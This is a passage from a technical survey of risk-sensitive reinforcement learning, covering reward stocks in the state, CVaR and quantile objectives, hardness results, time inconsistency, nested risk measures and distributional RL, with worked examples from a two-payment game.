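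Moghimi and colleagues extend the stock to discount weights that do not shrink by a constant factor. Under hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to describe people and animals, a payment t steps away might have weight 1/(1 + t). The first step of delay then halves a payment's value, but the tenth reduces it by only an eleventh. An agent with these weights prefers $1 now to $1.10 one step later, yet prefers $1.10 after 366 steps to $1 after 365. The stock update changes only in its divisor, which is now the ratio of the next step's weight to the current one. Because the agent also knows the time step, it can convert the stock back to the original units, and f no longer has to satisfy the scaling condition. However, the task must have a known, finite length, and the agent has to learn a separate rule for each time step.

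### How much larger the problem becomes

Adding the stock multiplies the number of states by the number of possible totals. In a task with 100 states and 50 steps, where each payment is a whole number from 0 to 10, the total can take 501 values. The agent may then face 50,100 combinations of state and stock, which is easily manageable. But if each step has two possible payments, and the amounts differ from step to step, 50 steps can produce more than 10¹⁵ different totals.

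Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, show that no cleverer method can avoid this growth in general. They study tasks in which every action has a non-negative whole-number cost, and ask whether some policy keeps the total cost within given limits with at least a given probability. One of their examples is a journey from Copenhagen to Kyoto that should take no more than 15 hours with probability above 0.9. Minimising the *expected* cost is a poor substitute, because someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average.

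Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty against the length of its description. A budget of one million takes 20 binary digits to write down, and each further digit doubles the number of totals to track. The method that adds the stock to the state therefore takes time exponential in the length of the description. Haase and Kiefer prove that the problem is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If the task can never return to an earlier state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably also intractable. Both results allow any combination of limits on the total, such as "between 10 and 20, or above 50".

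Deciding whether the cost stays within even a single limit with a given probability is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes many well-known scheduling and routing problems. This is true even when the agent has no choices to make and the task cannot return to an earlier state. By contrast, an algorithm can find the lowest expected cost in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from the limit, and a designer cannot avoid it by writing the reward differently.

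These worst cases depend on very precise amounts. Haase and Kiefer note that the running time is polynomial in the numerical value of the budget, since the agent can treat all costs beyond the largest limit alike. Counting in hundreds of dollars instead of single dollars leaves about a hundredth as many totals to track. If the aim is to reach a target, rounding every payment down is the cautious choice, because an agent whose rounded payments reach the target has also reached it with the real ones.

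With discounting, the stock can take a continuous range of values, so rounding is usually unavoidable. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, place it on an evenly spaced grid for the shortfall utility min(x, 0). They first show that the grid can be finite. If payments lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the rest of the episode can add or subtract at most 100. At a stock above 100, no shortfall is possible any more. Below −100, a shortfall is certain, and the best the agent can do is maximise its mean return. In both regions the exact stock makes no difference to the best action. A spacing of 0.1 between −100 and 100 then gives 2,001 grid points. Rounding up and rounding down give upper and lower bounds on the true optimum, and the gap shrinks in proportion to the spacing. (Their analysis of the grid assumes that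 payments are never positive, though they say that it can be adapted.)

More states do not necessarily mean that the agent needs more *data*. Chávez and Li consider an agent that knows the payments but has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. The number of samples that their method needs is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

S · A · T⁴ · L²/ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of original states and actions, T is the number of steps, L is the largest slope of f, and ε is the error that the designer will tolerate. The number of possible totals does not appear, because the agent already knows how each payment changes the stock and only has to learn how the original states change. For f(x) = x, the formula matches the best possible rate for ordinary expected return. It gives no guarantee for a threshold, whose slope at the jump is infinite.

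### When the reward arrives

Instead of using the telescoping reward, a designer can give a single reward of f(cₙ) at the end of the episode, as in the earlier example of a bonus for reaching 3. For a fixed starting stock, both versions rank all policies identically, since their totals differ only by the constant f(c₀). But an agent that receives its first reward after hundreds of steps has great difficulty learning which of its actions led to it.

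Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR has this problem in an extreme form, as Muni and colleagues explain. It is designed for endless tasks, which have no last step at which to give a reward, so the reward is zero at every step. Only the shape of the value function, which gives the expected utility from each state and stock, carries information about risk. The Bellman equation then requires only that the value now equal γ times the value at the next step. The only bounded solution is a function that is zero everywhere, which is useless. The correct value function is also a solution, but it falls without limit as the stock becomes more negative. A learning algorithm finds it only by starting from, and staying within, a narrow class of functions, which is hard to ensure with a neural network or with Q-learning.

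Muni and colleagues solve this by subtracting the utility of the current stock from the value function. The subtraction produces a reward at every step, which in the notation used here is

min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0).

This is the reward from Theorem 20 for the shortfall utility. Payments count only up to the agent's target. A payment of 2 gives a reward of 2 at a stock of −3, 1 at a stock of −1, and 0 at a stock of 0. The new value function is bounded, and repeatedly applying the Bellman equation converges to it from any bounded starting guess. One run of the algorithm covers the whole grid of stocks, so it works for every level of caution.

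Spreading the reward over time helps much less with a threshold. The utility is flat everywhere except at the jump, so the telescoping reward is still zero until the stock reaches zero. If success is rare, the agent may train for a long time without receiving any reward. A designer could train on the shortfall instead, but in some tasks this would produce a different policy. In the two-payment game with a target of 3, the threshold and the shortfall lead to the same plan. After a first payment of 0, the safe action leaves a shortfall of 2, while the risky action leaves a shortfall of 3 with probability 0.6, or 1.8 on average, so the agent takes the risk. But if the risky action paid 3 with probability only 0.3, its average shortfall would be 2.1, and the agent would play safe and give up its only chance of reaching the target.

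### Rewards after deployment

Once trained, an ordinary agent chooses its actions from the state alone, so the designer can remove whatever equipment measured the rewards during training. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy uses its accumulated reward must still receive each new reward after it has stopped learning, to keep its running total up to date. They present this as specific to tasks with several objectives, but it applies just as much to a task with a single reward signal and a curved f.

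In a video game, a simulator or online trading, rewards remain available after training, so the agent can track its running total without extra equipment. Vamplew and Foale cite projects in which robots learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle liquids, with thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers measuring their performance. A robot that relies on its running total would have to keep this equipment when deployed. An agent trained in a simulator may have received rewards based on internal variables that no sensor in the real world can measure.

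The stock also introduces a new source of error. If the first payment in the game is 2 but the counter records only 1, the stock will be −2 instead of −1, and the agent will gamble for a total it could have reached with certainty.

Vamplew and Foale note that the policy may not need the accumulated reward if the environment is fully deterministic, or if nonzero rewards come only on the last step. In both cases, the state already determines how much reward the agent has collected.

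Otherwise, they suggest training a model to predict the payments from the states and actions, and using its predictions after deployment. This is easier than learning a reward from human preferences, because the designer has recorded the true payments during training. But if payments are partly random, the model predicts their average, which can be misleading. In the two-payment game, the model would predict a first payment of 1 every time, so the stock would always be −2 and the agent would always take the risk. The agent would succeed with probability 0.4, below the 0.5 that an agent with no stock achieves by always playing safe.

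Vamplew and Foale find the same problem in an extension of their fairness example, where the agent's score is the smaller of two totals. An agent that sees the true rewards can score 4 every time. If it sees predicted rewards instead, the same policy averages 2, although a different first action would guarantee 3. They conclude that if the true rewards will be missing after deployment, the agent should train on the predicted ones from the start.

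That works in their example but would fail in the two-payment game. The predicted totals are 2 for "always safe" and 2.2 for "always risky", so no plan would appear to reach 3 and the agent would learn nothing. It seems better to use the predictions only for the stock the agent sees and calculate its training reward from the true payments. The agent would then learn that its stock is uninformative and play safe every time, which is the best it can do without knowing the first payment.

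## Tail averages, quantiles and variance

Even with the stock in the state, a per-step reward gives every finished episode a fixed score. Under CVaR, the value of a return depends on what else the policy produces. In the two-payment game at τ = ½, "always safe" returns 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its worst half consists of the 1s, so its CVaR would stay at 1 even if every 3 became 100. Under "safe after 2, risky after 0", the worst half includes some of the 3s, so the same change would raise the CVaR from 1.2 to 40.

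A designer can still optimise CVaR with ordinary rewards, but has to search through a family of reward functions instead of writing down one.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

The search rests on the formula given earlier for the CVaR of discrete returns, which is due to the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev. With b in place of ν, it is:

CVaR_τ(G) = max over b of { b − (1/τ) · E[(b − G)₊] }.

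The number b is a benchmark, and (b − G)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses it. The formula can be derived in three steps:

1. Raise b by a small amount δ. The first term grows by δ. The shortfall grows by δ in every episode whose return is at most b, so the second term grows by δ · P(G ≤ b)/τ.
2. The expression therefore rises while P(G ≤ b) is below τ and falls once it is above τ. It peaks at the τ-quantile, q.
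3. Setting b = q and collecting terms gives (1/τ) · { Σ_{g<q} g · P(G = g) + q · (τ − P(G < q)) }.

The expression in braces weights each return below q by its full probability, and q by the probability needed to bring the total up to τ. Dividing by τ gives the average over the worst fraction τ of returns.

For a fixed b, the policy affects only the average shortfall. Minimising that is the same as maximising the expected utility E[min(G − b, 0)], for which the agent needs only the stock, starting at −b, and a reward that counts payments up to the target. The designer wants the best policy and the best b, and two maxima can trade places:

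max over policies of CVaR_τ(G) = max over b of { b − (1/τ) · (smallest achievable E[(b − G)₊]) }.

So the designer solves the inner problem for each b and keeps the best result.

### The search in the two-payment game

At τ = ½, the expression to maximise is b − 2E[(b − G)₊].

| Plan | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | CVaR at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
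| Always risky | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Safe after 2, risky after 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Risky after 2, safe after 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

Each plan's CVaR is the largest entry in its row, and the highest CVaR is 1.2, at b = 3. With b = 3, the stock starts at −3, and the plan that minimises the average shortfall is "safe after 2, risky after 0", as in the previous section's example with a target of 3.

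The reward for b = 3 makes the right plan optimal but ranks some of the others wrongly. It ranks "always risky" above "risky after 2, safe after 0" (0.6 to 0.4), although "always risky" has the lower CVaR (0.8 to 1). A designer who guessed b = 2 would end up training one of the two plans whose CVaR is 1.

In a small task, the search takes little computation because one backward solution covers every starting stock and therefore every b. The grid for b doesn't have to be fine. For any policy, raising b increases the expression by at most the same amount, so using the grid point just below the best b lowers the value by at most the grid spacing.

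A learning agent has no such table of solutions. *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) instead alternates between the two maximisations. Its algorithm collects a batch of episodes with the current policy and sets b to the best value for that batch, which for CVaR is a quantile of the observed totals. It then adds the running total and the current discount weight to the recorded states, gives the resulting utility as a reward at the end of each episode, and updates the policy on the batch with any standard learning algorithm. The method needs only one or two extra state variables and one extra number to optimise.

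Alternation guarantees only a local optimum. In the game, suppose τ = 0.49 and the algorithm starts at b = 1. The two plans that never return less than 1 have no shortfall, so they tie for best. The best b for both is again 1, so the algorithm stops at a CVaR of 1, even though "safe after 2, risky after 0" has a CVaR of 1.16. It seems wise to start from several values of b.

### Other objectives with a free benchmark

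CVaR belongs to a family called *optimized certainty equivalents*, which Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, define as

max over b of { b + E[u(G − b)] }.

Here u is a concave utility that never decreases, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or a kink there that allows a slope of 1). One can think of someone who commits to spending b before learning an uncertain income G, and who values whatever is left over, or missing, by u. The best b depends on the policy in a different way for each u:

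| u(x) | Objective | Best b for a given policy |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, 0)/τ | CVaR at τ | its τ-quantile |
| (1 − exp(−λx))/λ | entropic risk measure | its certainty equivalent |
| x − λx² | mean minus λ times variance | its mean |

The entropic risk measure needs no search over b, because every b gives the same ranking of policies. The quadratic in the last row falls once x exceeds 1/(2λ), so an extra gain can lower the score. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that stays flat beyond that point. This version is the smallest correction to mean-variance that prevents extra gains from lowering the score.

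*Spectral* risk measures are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. One example is half the mean plus half the CVaR at ½. Under this measure, "safe after 2, risky after 0" scores 1.65, the reverse scores 1.55, and both constant plans score 1.5. The mean is CVaR at τ = 1 and needs no benchmark, so this example needs only one b. In general, each level has its own quantile and therefore its own b. With five levels and 100 candidate values for each b, a plain grid has ten billion combinations.

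The same method works for some objectives that guard against a wrong model. Chávez and Li study scores defined as the lowest average total reward over all distributions within a set distance of the predicted one. For a broad class of distances, the designer searches over two numbers, and the inner problem is again to maximize an expected utility of the total reward.

### Why variance is hard to control

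For mean minus λ times variance, the inner utility is G − λ(G − b)². Expanding the square and dropping the constant gives a multiple of G − β′G², with β′ = λ/(1 + 2λb), as long as 1 + 2λb is positive. Cacciamani and colleagues note that maximising the expectation of G − β′G² can in principle find the best trade-offs between mean and variance, but the β′ that matches a given λ is unknown in advance. This is because β′ depends on b, and the right b is the mean of G under the best policy, which the designer doesn't have yet.

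With λ = 0.1, "safe after 2, risky after 0" scores highest in the game, at 1.911 compared with 1.9 for "always safe". The matching b is 2.1, so β′ is about 0.07.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) show in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that in large tasks it can be very hard to decide whether some policy has a mean return of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. The problem is NP-hard even when the variance must be zero. A task built from a list of positive whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, shows why. With probability ½ the episode ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to add that number to its return or subtract it. The variance is zero only if these choices also give a return of 0, as in 3 + 5 − 8. A zero-variance policy therefore exists exactly when the list can be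 split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether it can is a classic NP-hard problem.

That proof relies on large reward values. If the agent sees the running total and may randomise, an algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in the numerical size of the rewards, much as with the stock in general. The algorithm can treat E[G] and E[G²] as two separate objectives because both are linear in the return distribution, even though the variance E[G²] − (E[G])² is not.

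Without the running total, the problem stays hard even when every reward is 1, −1 or 0. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show this using a logic puzzle, which asks whether several variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the matching task, the episode usually starts with a randomly chosen clause, but occasionally it ends at once with a return of 0. The agent picks one of the clause's three parts and receives 1 if that part requires its variable to be true, or −1 if it requires it to be false. It then moves to a state for that variable and chooses a second reward of 1 or −1. Because some episodes return 0, zero variance requires the second reward to cancel the first every time. An agent that sees only the current state has to make the same choice however it got there, so it can achieve zero variance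 only by solving the puzzle. Adding the running total enlarges the state space but makes this task trivial, because the agent can simply choose the opposite of the reward it has already received.

Under a limit on variance, an agent that chooses randomly can also get a higher mean reward than any deterministic agent. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed ½. A deterministic agent has to take the first action, so its mean is 0. An agent that takes the second action a quarter of the time has a mean of ¼ and a variance of about 0.44.

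A more basic objection to variance as a goal, raised by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, is that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to bring its total back towards the average. Bowling and colleagues' agent does this when it turns down a reward of 1 because it already has one. This behaviour suits a factory that wants identical parts, one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, but few designers would want it from an agent that manages money. Finance nevertheless uses the variance criterion widely, and *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes earlier work as having no efficient method for this optimization problem.

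### Tracking a risk level instead of the total

The stock can range over a wide interval. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed instead adding the current *risk level*, which always lies between 0 and 1, to the state. Many later papers built on their method, but it turned out to be wrong.

The worst half of all episodes in the two-payment game contains some fraction of the episodes that begin with a 0 and some fraction of those that begin with a 2. These fractions are the risk levels after each payment. Under the plan "safe after 2, risky after 0", the worst half can consist of all the episodes that begin with a 0, so the risk level is 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 2. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, so the CVaR of the whole plan is the mean return after a 0, which is 1.2.

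In general, CVaR is the lowest value that any such split produces. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule correctly evaluates any fixed policy. Chow and colleagues' method also uses the rule to choose the policy, by letting the agent take the best action in each state for each risk level. In the two-payment game, this gives the right value, 1.2.

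Hau and colleagues found a small task where it fails. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A it can decline a gamble, for a return of 0, or accept it, for 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. In B it receives 10. With τ = ½, the value of a split depends on how much of the worst half comes from A:

| Share of the worst half from A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
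| Decline | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Accept | 10 | −14 | 4 | 40 |
| Better of the two | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 |

The CVaR of each policy is the lowest value in its row, so declining scores 0, accepting scores −14, and the best achievable CVaR is 0. The method instead takes the lowest value in the bottom row and reports 4, which no policy achieves. It lets the agent choose an action after the split, but the action determines which episodes are the worst. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. The search over b avoids this problem because it combines two maxima, whose order doesn't matter, while this method swaps a maximum with a minimum.

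Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to risk levels that contradict the agent's actions. In their version of the task, the computed policy takes one action in A at levels up to ½ and another at higher levels. The method assigns A a level of ½, so the agent takes the first action. But with that action, the worst half of outcomes all comes from A, so the level should have been 1. At that level, the policy takes the other action. Godbout and Durand prove that the computed value is never below the policy's true CVaR, and that the two are equal if and only if some assignment of levels avoids such contradictions. Any error therefore makes a policy look safer than it is. Hau and colleagues note that researchers had already applied the method to motion planning for automated vehicles.

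Godbout and Durand also rule out a single policy based on risk levels that serves every initial τ, which many researchers had hoped for. In their task, the level on reaching A is ½ whether the initial τ is ¼, ½ or ¾, but the best action in A is different each time. A policy that depends only on the state and the level therefore cannot choose the best action in all three cases. They advise practitioners to train for one chosen degree of caution. This is not strictly necessary with the stock, because a policy that works from every starting stock contains the best plan for every τ, and the designer only has to pick the right b.

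The risk level does work for *quantiles*. Hau and colleagues use the upper quantile, the highest level c such that the return falls short of c with probability at most τ. A given c is achievable if the agent can set a failure allowance for each intermediate outcome, averaging at most τ, and meet each one. In the two-payment game with c = 3 and τ = 0.3, the agent can allow itself a 60% chance of failure after a 0 and none after a 2, which averages 30%. The risky action meets the first allowance and the safe action meets the second, so 3 is achievable. Here the agent chooses both the actions and the split, so there are again two maximizations.

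A designer can also use the stock to find the best quantile, by computing the highest chance of reaching each target and keeping the highest target that can be reached with probability at least 1 − τ. In the game, the best chances of reaching 2, 3 and 4 are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, so the best quantile at τ = 0.3 is again 3. The same plan's left quantile at τ = 0.3 is 0. Hau and colleagues show that an earlier method for left quantiles made an error on this point, and that the total allowance for left quantiles must stay strictly below τ.

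| Objective | Search with the stock or λ | Risk level, fixed policy | Risk level, choosing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | works | works | fails |
| Entropic value-at-risk | works | works after a correction | fails |
| Quantile | works | works | works |

### Plans that an agent later abandons

Suppose an agent in the two-payment game starts with the best plan for CVaR at ½, but applies CVaR at ½ again after the first payment. For the second choice alone, the safe action has a CVaR of 1 and the alternative has a CVaR of 0, so the agent always plays safe. This lowers the CVaR of the whole game from 1.2 to 1. Economists call this change of plan *time inconsistency*.

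Adding the stock to the state doesn't prevent this. Ávila Pires and colleagues require objectives to be *indifferent to mixtures*, meaning that if one policy scores at least as well as another from every state and stock, it must also do so when the starting state and stock are random. CVaR violates this condition, because safe beats risky after either first payment but loses over the whole game. They prove that without this condition, an agent that picks the best-scoring action in each state can miss the best policy.

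The remedy is to choose b once, at the start, and keep it. If b is fixed at 3, the agent minimises its average shortfall below 3. After a 0, the risky action still gives the smaller average shortfall, 1.8 against 2, so an agent that executes its trained policy will stick to the plan. An agent that replans during the episode and sets a new b each time may abandon it.

Gagne and Dayan give an example at τ = 0.1 in which bad luck makes an agent abandon its plan. An action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. At the start, planning to take the gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and planning to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0. But once the agent reaches the choice, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so an agent that still uses τ = 0.1 takes the sure 0 instead. To keep to the plan, it would have to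 raise τ to 1 at that point, because everything that can happen after the choice is already in the worst tenth of outcomes as judged from the start.

Whether the original plan should bind the agent depends on who bears the risk. Someone who runs thousands of separate episodes and cares about the worst tenth of them has no reason to let the agent reconsider. The answer is less clear for a medical system, because a patient whose treatment has started badly might reject a gamble justified only by an average calculated before the treatment began.

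### Nested measures

A designer who wants caution at every stage can use a nested measure, which scores what remains at each step. Mortensen and Talebi write the resulting Bellman equation as

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · ρ(V(s′)) },

where ρ is the risk measure, applied to the random value of the next state s′. Some optimal policy then depends only on the current state, and the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that repeat a static measure in this way. The mean and, without discounting, the entropic risk measure are both static and time-consistent, because repeating them changes nothing.

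A nested measure can be far more risk-averse than one would expect from its τ. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that a loss of 5 occurs only after four unlikely events in a row, each with probability 0.1. At the start, the loss has a probability of one in ten thousand, but at each of the four steps the path to it makes up the worst tenth of the possible outcomes. Nested CVaR at τ = 0.1 therefore gives the loss full weight at every step, and the agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid the risk. Over n steps, nested CVaR at level τ can give full weight to events with a probability of only τⁿ, so a τ that seems moderate in a short task may be extreme in a long one.

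Gagne and Dayan also compare the approaches on a grid where leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom costs 15. Moving right carries twice the risk of slipping downwards. At τ = 0.18, the agent that keeps its original plan heads right from every square, even next to the bottom edge. The agent that applies CVaR afresh sets off to the right but turns back after a slip, and the nested agent heads left from the start. At much higher or lower values of τ, the three behave more alike. (They computed the first agent's plan with the risk-level method that Hau and colleagues later showed to be unreliable, so it may not be the true optimum.)

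Mortensen and Talebi treat static and nested measures as separate modelling choices. A static measure limits the risk of the whole episode but may let the agent pass through very dangerous states, which is unacceptable in some applications. A nested measure controls the risk at every step, but the agent gives up opportunities that a static measure would allow. It fits best when each stage must be acceptable on its own, for example because someone may take over from the agent at any point.

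Nested measures are easier to plan with, but an agent may still need a lot of data to learn them. For CVaR, Mortensen and Talebi prove that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/τ². If u is minus infinity for some losses, no number of samples is enough for every task. This includes the worst-case measure, because the worst outcome can be so rare that the samples never include it.

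Static risk measures also conflict with step-by-step planning when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* considers law-invariant risk measures over the possible models and proves that, under mild conditions, only the mean, the worst case and the best case allow ordinary dynamic programming. For other measures, it suggests using a larger state, nested measures or direct gradient methods.

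### Penalising uneven rewards

Some designers care about how rewards arrive as well as their total. Cacciamani and colleagues explain that the timing of profits and losses affects financing and budgets, and that measures of the total return don't capture it. *Reward volatility* is the sum of the squared differences between each step's reward and the policy's average reward per step. A designer subtracts a multiple of it from the expected return.

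The volatility penalty is much closer to an ordinary reward than a penalty on the variance of total reward is. Cacciamani and colleagues note that, in tasks of fixed length, the best trade-offs between mean and volatility should come from maximising the plain sum of r − β′r² for suitable values of β′. The agent does not need a stock (a running record of past reward), but the penalty does not account for whether rewards at different steps offset one another. In the coin example, "repeat" collects a total of 2 or 0 and "switch" always collects a total of 1, but they have the same volatility because both receive 1 or 0 with equal probability at each step.

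Reward volatility also penalises predictable unevenness. A plan that is certain to give rewards of 0 and then 10 has a volatility of 50. A trader selling a large holding may expect the biggest losses at the beginning, when most of it is still unsold, and this penalty would push an agent to even them out. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore measure each reward against its own average at that time step, so a fully predictable plan has no risk, however uneven its rewards. The designer must then find an unknown number for every step instead of just one, and the new penalty does not reduce to a fixed transformation of the rewards.

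They recommend the older measure for hedging, where the aim is to offset the gains and losses of an existing portfolio and a good policy produces similar results in every period anyway. The newer measure suits tasks with a known end date and an uneven but predictable schedule.

In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the variance of the return is at most the number of steps times the newer measure. "Repeat" reaches this limit: its two steps each have a variance of ¼, so the measure is ½, and its return has a variance of 1. "Switch" also has a measure of ½, but its return has a variance of 0. A low penalty therefore guarantees a fairly steady total, but the penalty isn't always low when the total is steady.

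The guarantee fails when episode length is random. A machine that earns exactly 1 per day until it breaks down has zero volatility on either measure, however unpredictable the breakdown. A designer who worries about early breakdowns has to score the total reward.

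## What learning the whole return distribution adds

An ordinary agent learns only the average return of each action, which doesn't show how likely an early breakdown or a large loss is. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, the agent learns to predict the whole return distribution. The designer can then score the agent's policy by any measure of that distribution. Training the agent to optimize that measure is harder, and usually still requires the running total of reward.

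### The distributional Bellman equation

Let G(s, a) be the random return that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to a fixed policy. According to the distributional Bellman equation,

G(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γ · G(S′, A′),

where R is the next reward, S′ is the next state and A′ is the policy's action there. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) traces the distributional version back to work by Sobel in 1982. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning algorithm on it and obtained state-of-the-art results on Atari video games.

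The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a network has to approximate the distribution. A *categorical* network uses a fixed list of returns and learns the probability of each. A *quantile* network fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, so for each action it outputs K numbers, each with probability 1/K. The k-th number estimates the quantile at level (2k − 1)/(2K). With K = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the network should output 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 for the risky action of the two-payment game.

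The network learns each τ-quantile by minimizing an asymmetric penalty. If its estimate is q and a sampled return is g, the penalty is τ(g − q) when g is above q and (1 − τ)(q − g) when it is below. At τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. As q increases, the average penalty changes at the rate P(G ≤ q) − τ, so it is lowest when q is the τ-quantile. The agent can get samples before an episode ends by taking one step and adding the reward to the discounted quantiles it already stores for the next state.

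Too few quantiles can distort even the average. With K = 3, the network stores the risky action's returns as 0, 0, 3. Their mean is 1 instead of 1.2, so the risky action appears no better than the safe one. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that quantile updates do not in general learn the mean exactly, while categorical updates do if the fixed list covers the range of returns. They also built a network that stores other statistics, including the mean itself. With 11 numbers per action, it had a higher average score on 57 Atari games than a network with 200 quantiles, and they suspect the exact mean is part of the reason.

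### Which statistics a recursion can compute exactly

It would be simpler to store only the statistic that the designer cares about. Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics *Bellman closed* if one can compute their values at any state and action from the reward, the discount factor and the same statistics one step later, with a formula that works in every environment. The mean is Bellman closed. The mean and the variance together are closed too, because

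E[(R + γG′)²] = E[R²] + 2γ · E[R · G′] + γ² · E[G′²],

where G′ is the return from the next step on. For "always risky" in the two-payment game, the first payment has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2, and the second has a mean of 1.2 and a mean square of 3.6. The mean square of the total is therefore 2 + 2 × 1 × 1.2 + 3.6 = 8, and subtracting 2.2² gives a variance of 3.16.

The median is not closed. A sure 0 and the risky action both have a median of 0. If a reward of 0 or 2 comes first, with equal probability, the median total stays at 0 for the sure 0 but becomes 2 for the risky action. No formula that uses only the later medians can produce both results.

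Such failures are typical. Rowland and colleagues prove that, for statistics of the form E[h(G)] in discounted tasks, every finite closed set is equivalent to the averages of G, G² and so on up to some power. Marthe and colleagues explain that, without discounting, closed sets can also include averages of exponentials of G and of powers of G multiplied by exponentials. The probability of reaching a target is not among these statistics because it depends on the probability of reaching what remains of the target after the next reward, and that remainder can be any amount. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) shows that adding other statistics cannot make a quantile closed, but that the maximum and minimum can be closed even though neither has the form E[h(G)].

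All of this is about evaluating a fixed policy. A recursion can compute the variance of any policy's return exactly, but finding a policy whose return has a given mean and a low enough variance is NP-hard.

### How large the approximation error can be

Marthe and colleagues bound the error for quantile networks in undiscounted tasks of fixed length. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the gap between two distributions' quantiles averaged over all levels. Storing the risky action's return distribution as 0, 0, 3 gives the wrong quantile only between levels 0.6 and 0.667, where it is off by 3, so the distance is 0.2.

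Replacing a distribution by N quantiles causes an error of at most Δ/(2N), where Δ is the range of possible returns. The recursion does this once per step. Adding rewards and mixing next states never magnifies an existing error, so the errors at most add up. After H steps, the total is at most

H · Δ/(2N) ≤ H² · Δ_R/(2N),

where Δ_R is the range of a single reward. For an expected utility whose slope never exceeds L, the error in the score is at most L times as large. The same holds for CVaR at level τ with L = 1/τ.

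They tested the bounds with 1,000 quantiles on a chain of 70 steps that each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, because the exact return distribution is easy to compute. They report that the bound on the distance was only about twice the actual error. The error in CVaR grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, but its bound was looser. At τ = 0.1 the CVaR bound is 24.5, a weak guarantee for a return that averages 35.

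The guarantee can be even weaker in tasks that never end. For rewards between −1 and 1, Rowland and colleagues show that the average error of K quantiles is at most 2(5 − 2γ)/((1 − γ)²K). With γ = 0.99 and 200 quantiles, this bound is 302, which is larger than the entire range of possible returns, 200. They note that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice, but a designer who relies on a predicted tail should compare it with the returns from actual episodes.

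### Predicting risk and acting on it

The safest use of a predicted distribution is to evaluate a policy that the agent already has, which does not change the agent's behavior. A designer can train a robot in the usual way and then use the prediction to estimate its chance of a large loss. The same prediction can be used for every objective, so the designer can also compare several trained policies on a measure chosen later.

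Many distributional agents predict the whole distribution but choose the action with the highest *mean*. In the two-payment game, such an agent always takes the risk, as an ordinary agent does. Marthe and colleagues attribute the practical benefit to more stable learning and better exploration. The predictions can be less stable, however, and Bellemare and colleagues found that they may not converge while the policy is still changing. For example, if two actions have the same mean but different spreads, the agent can switch between them forever without changing its expected return.

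With a small change to the program, an agent can also choose the action whose future reward has the best CVaR. It then makes the stepwise choices described in the previous section, which can lower the CVaR of the whole return. Moghimi and Ku (2025) point out in *Beyond CVaR* that this procedure optimises neither the static measure nor the nested one.

The underlying problem remains even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose the agent needs a total of 3 and knows exactly what each action will add:

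| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adding at least 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of adding at least 3 | 0 | 0.4 |

The top row applies after a first reward of 2, and the bottom row applies after a first reward of 0. The distribution of future reward contains both rows but no information about which one applies. Passing back whole distributions therefore did not add to the objectives that backward recursion can optimise on the original state.

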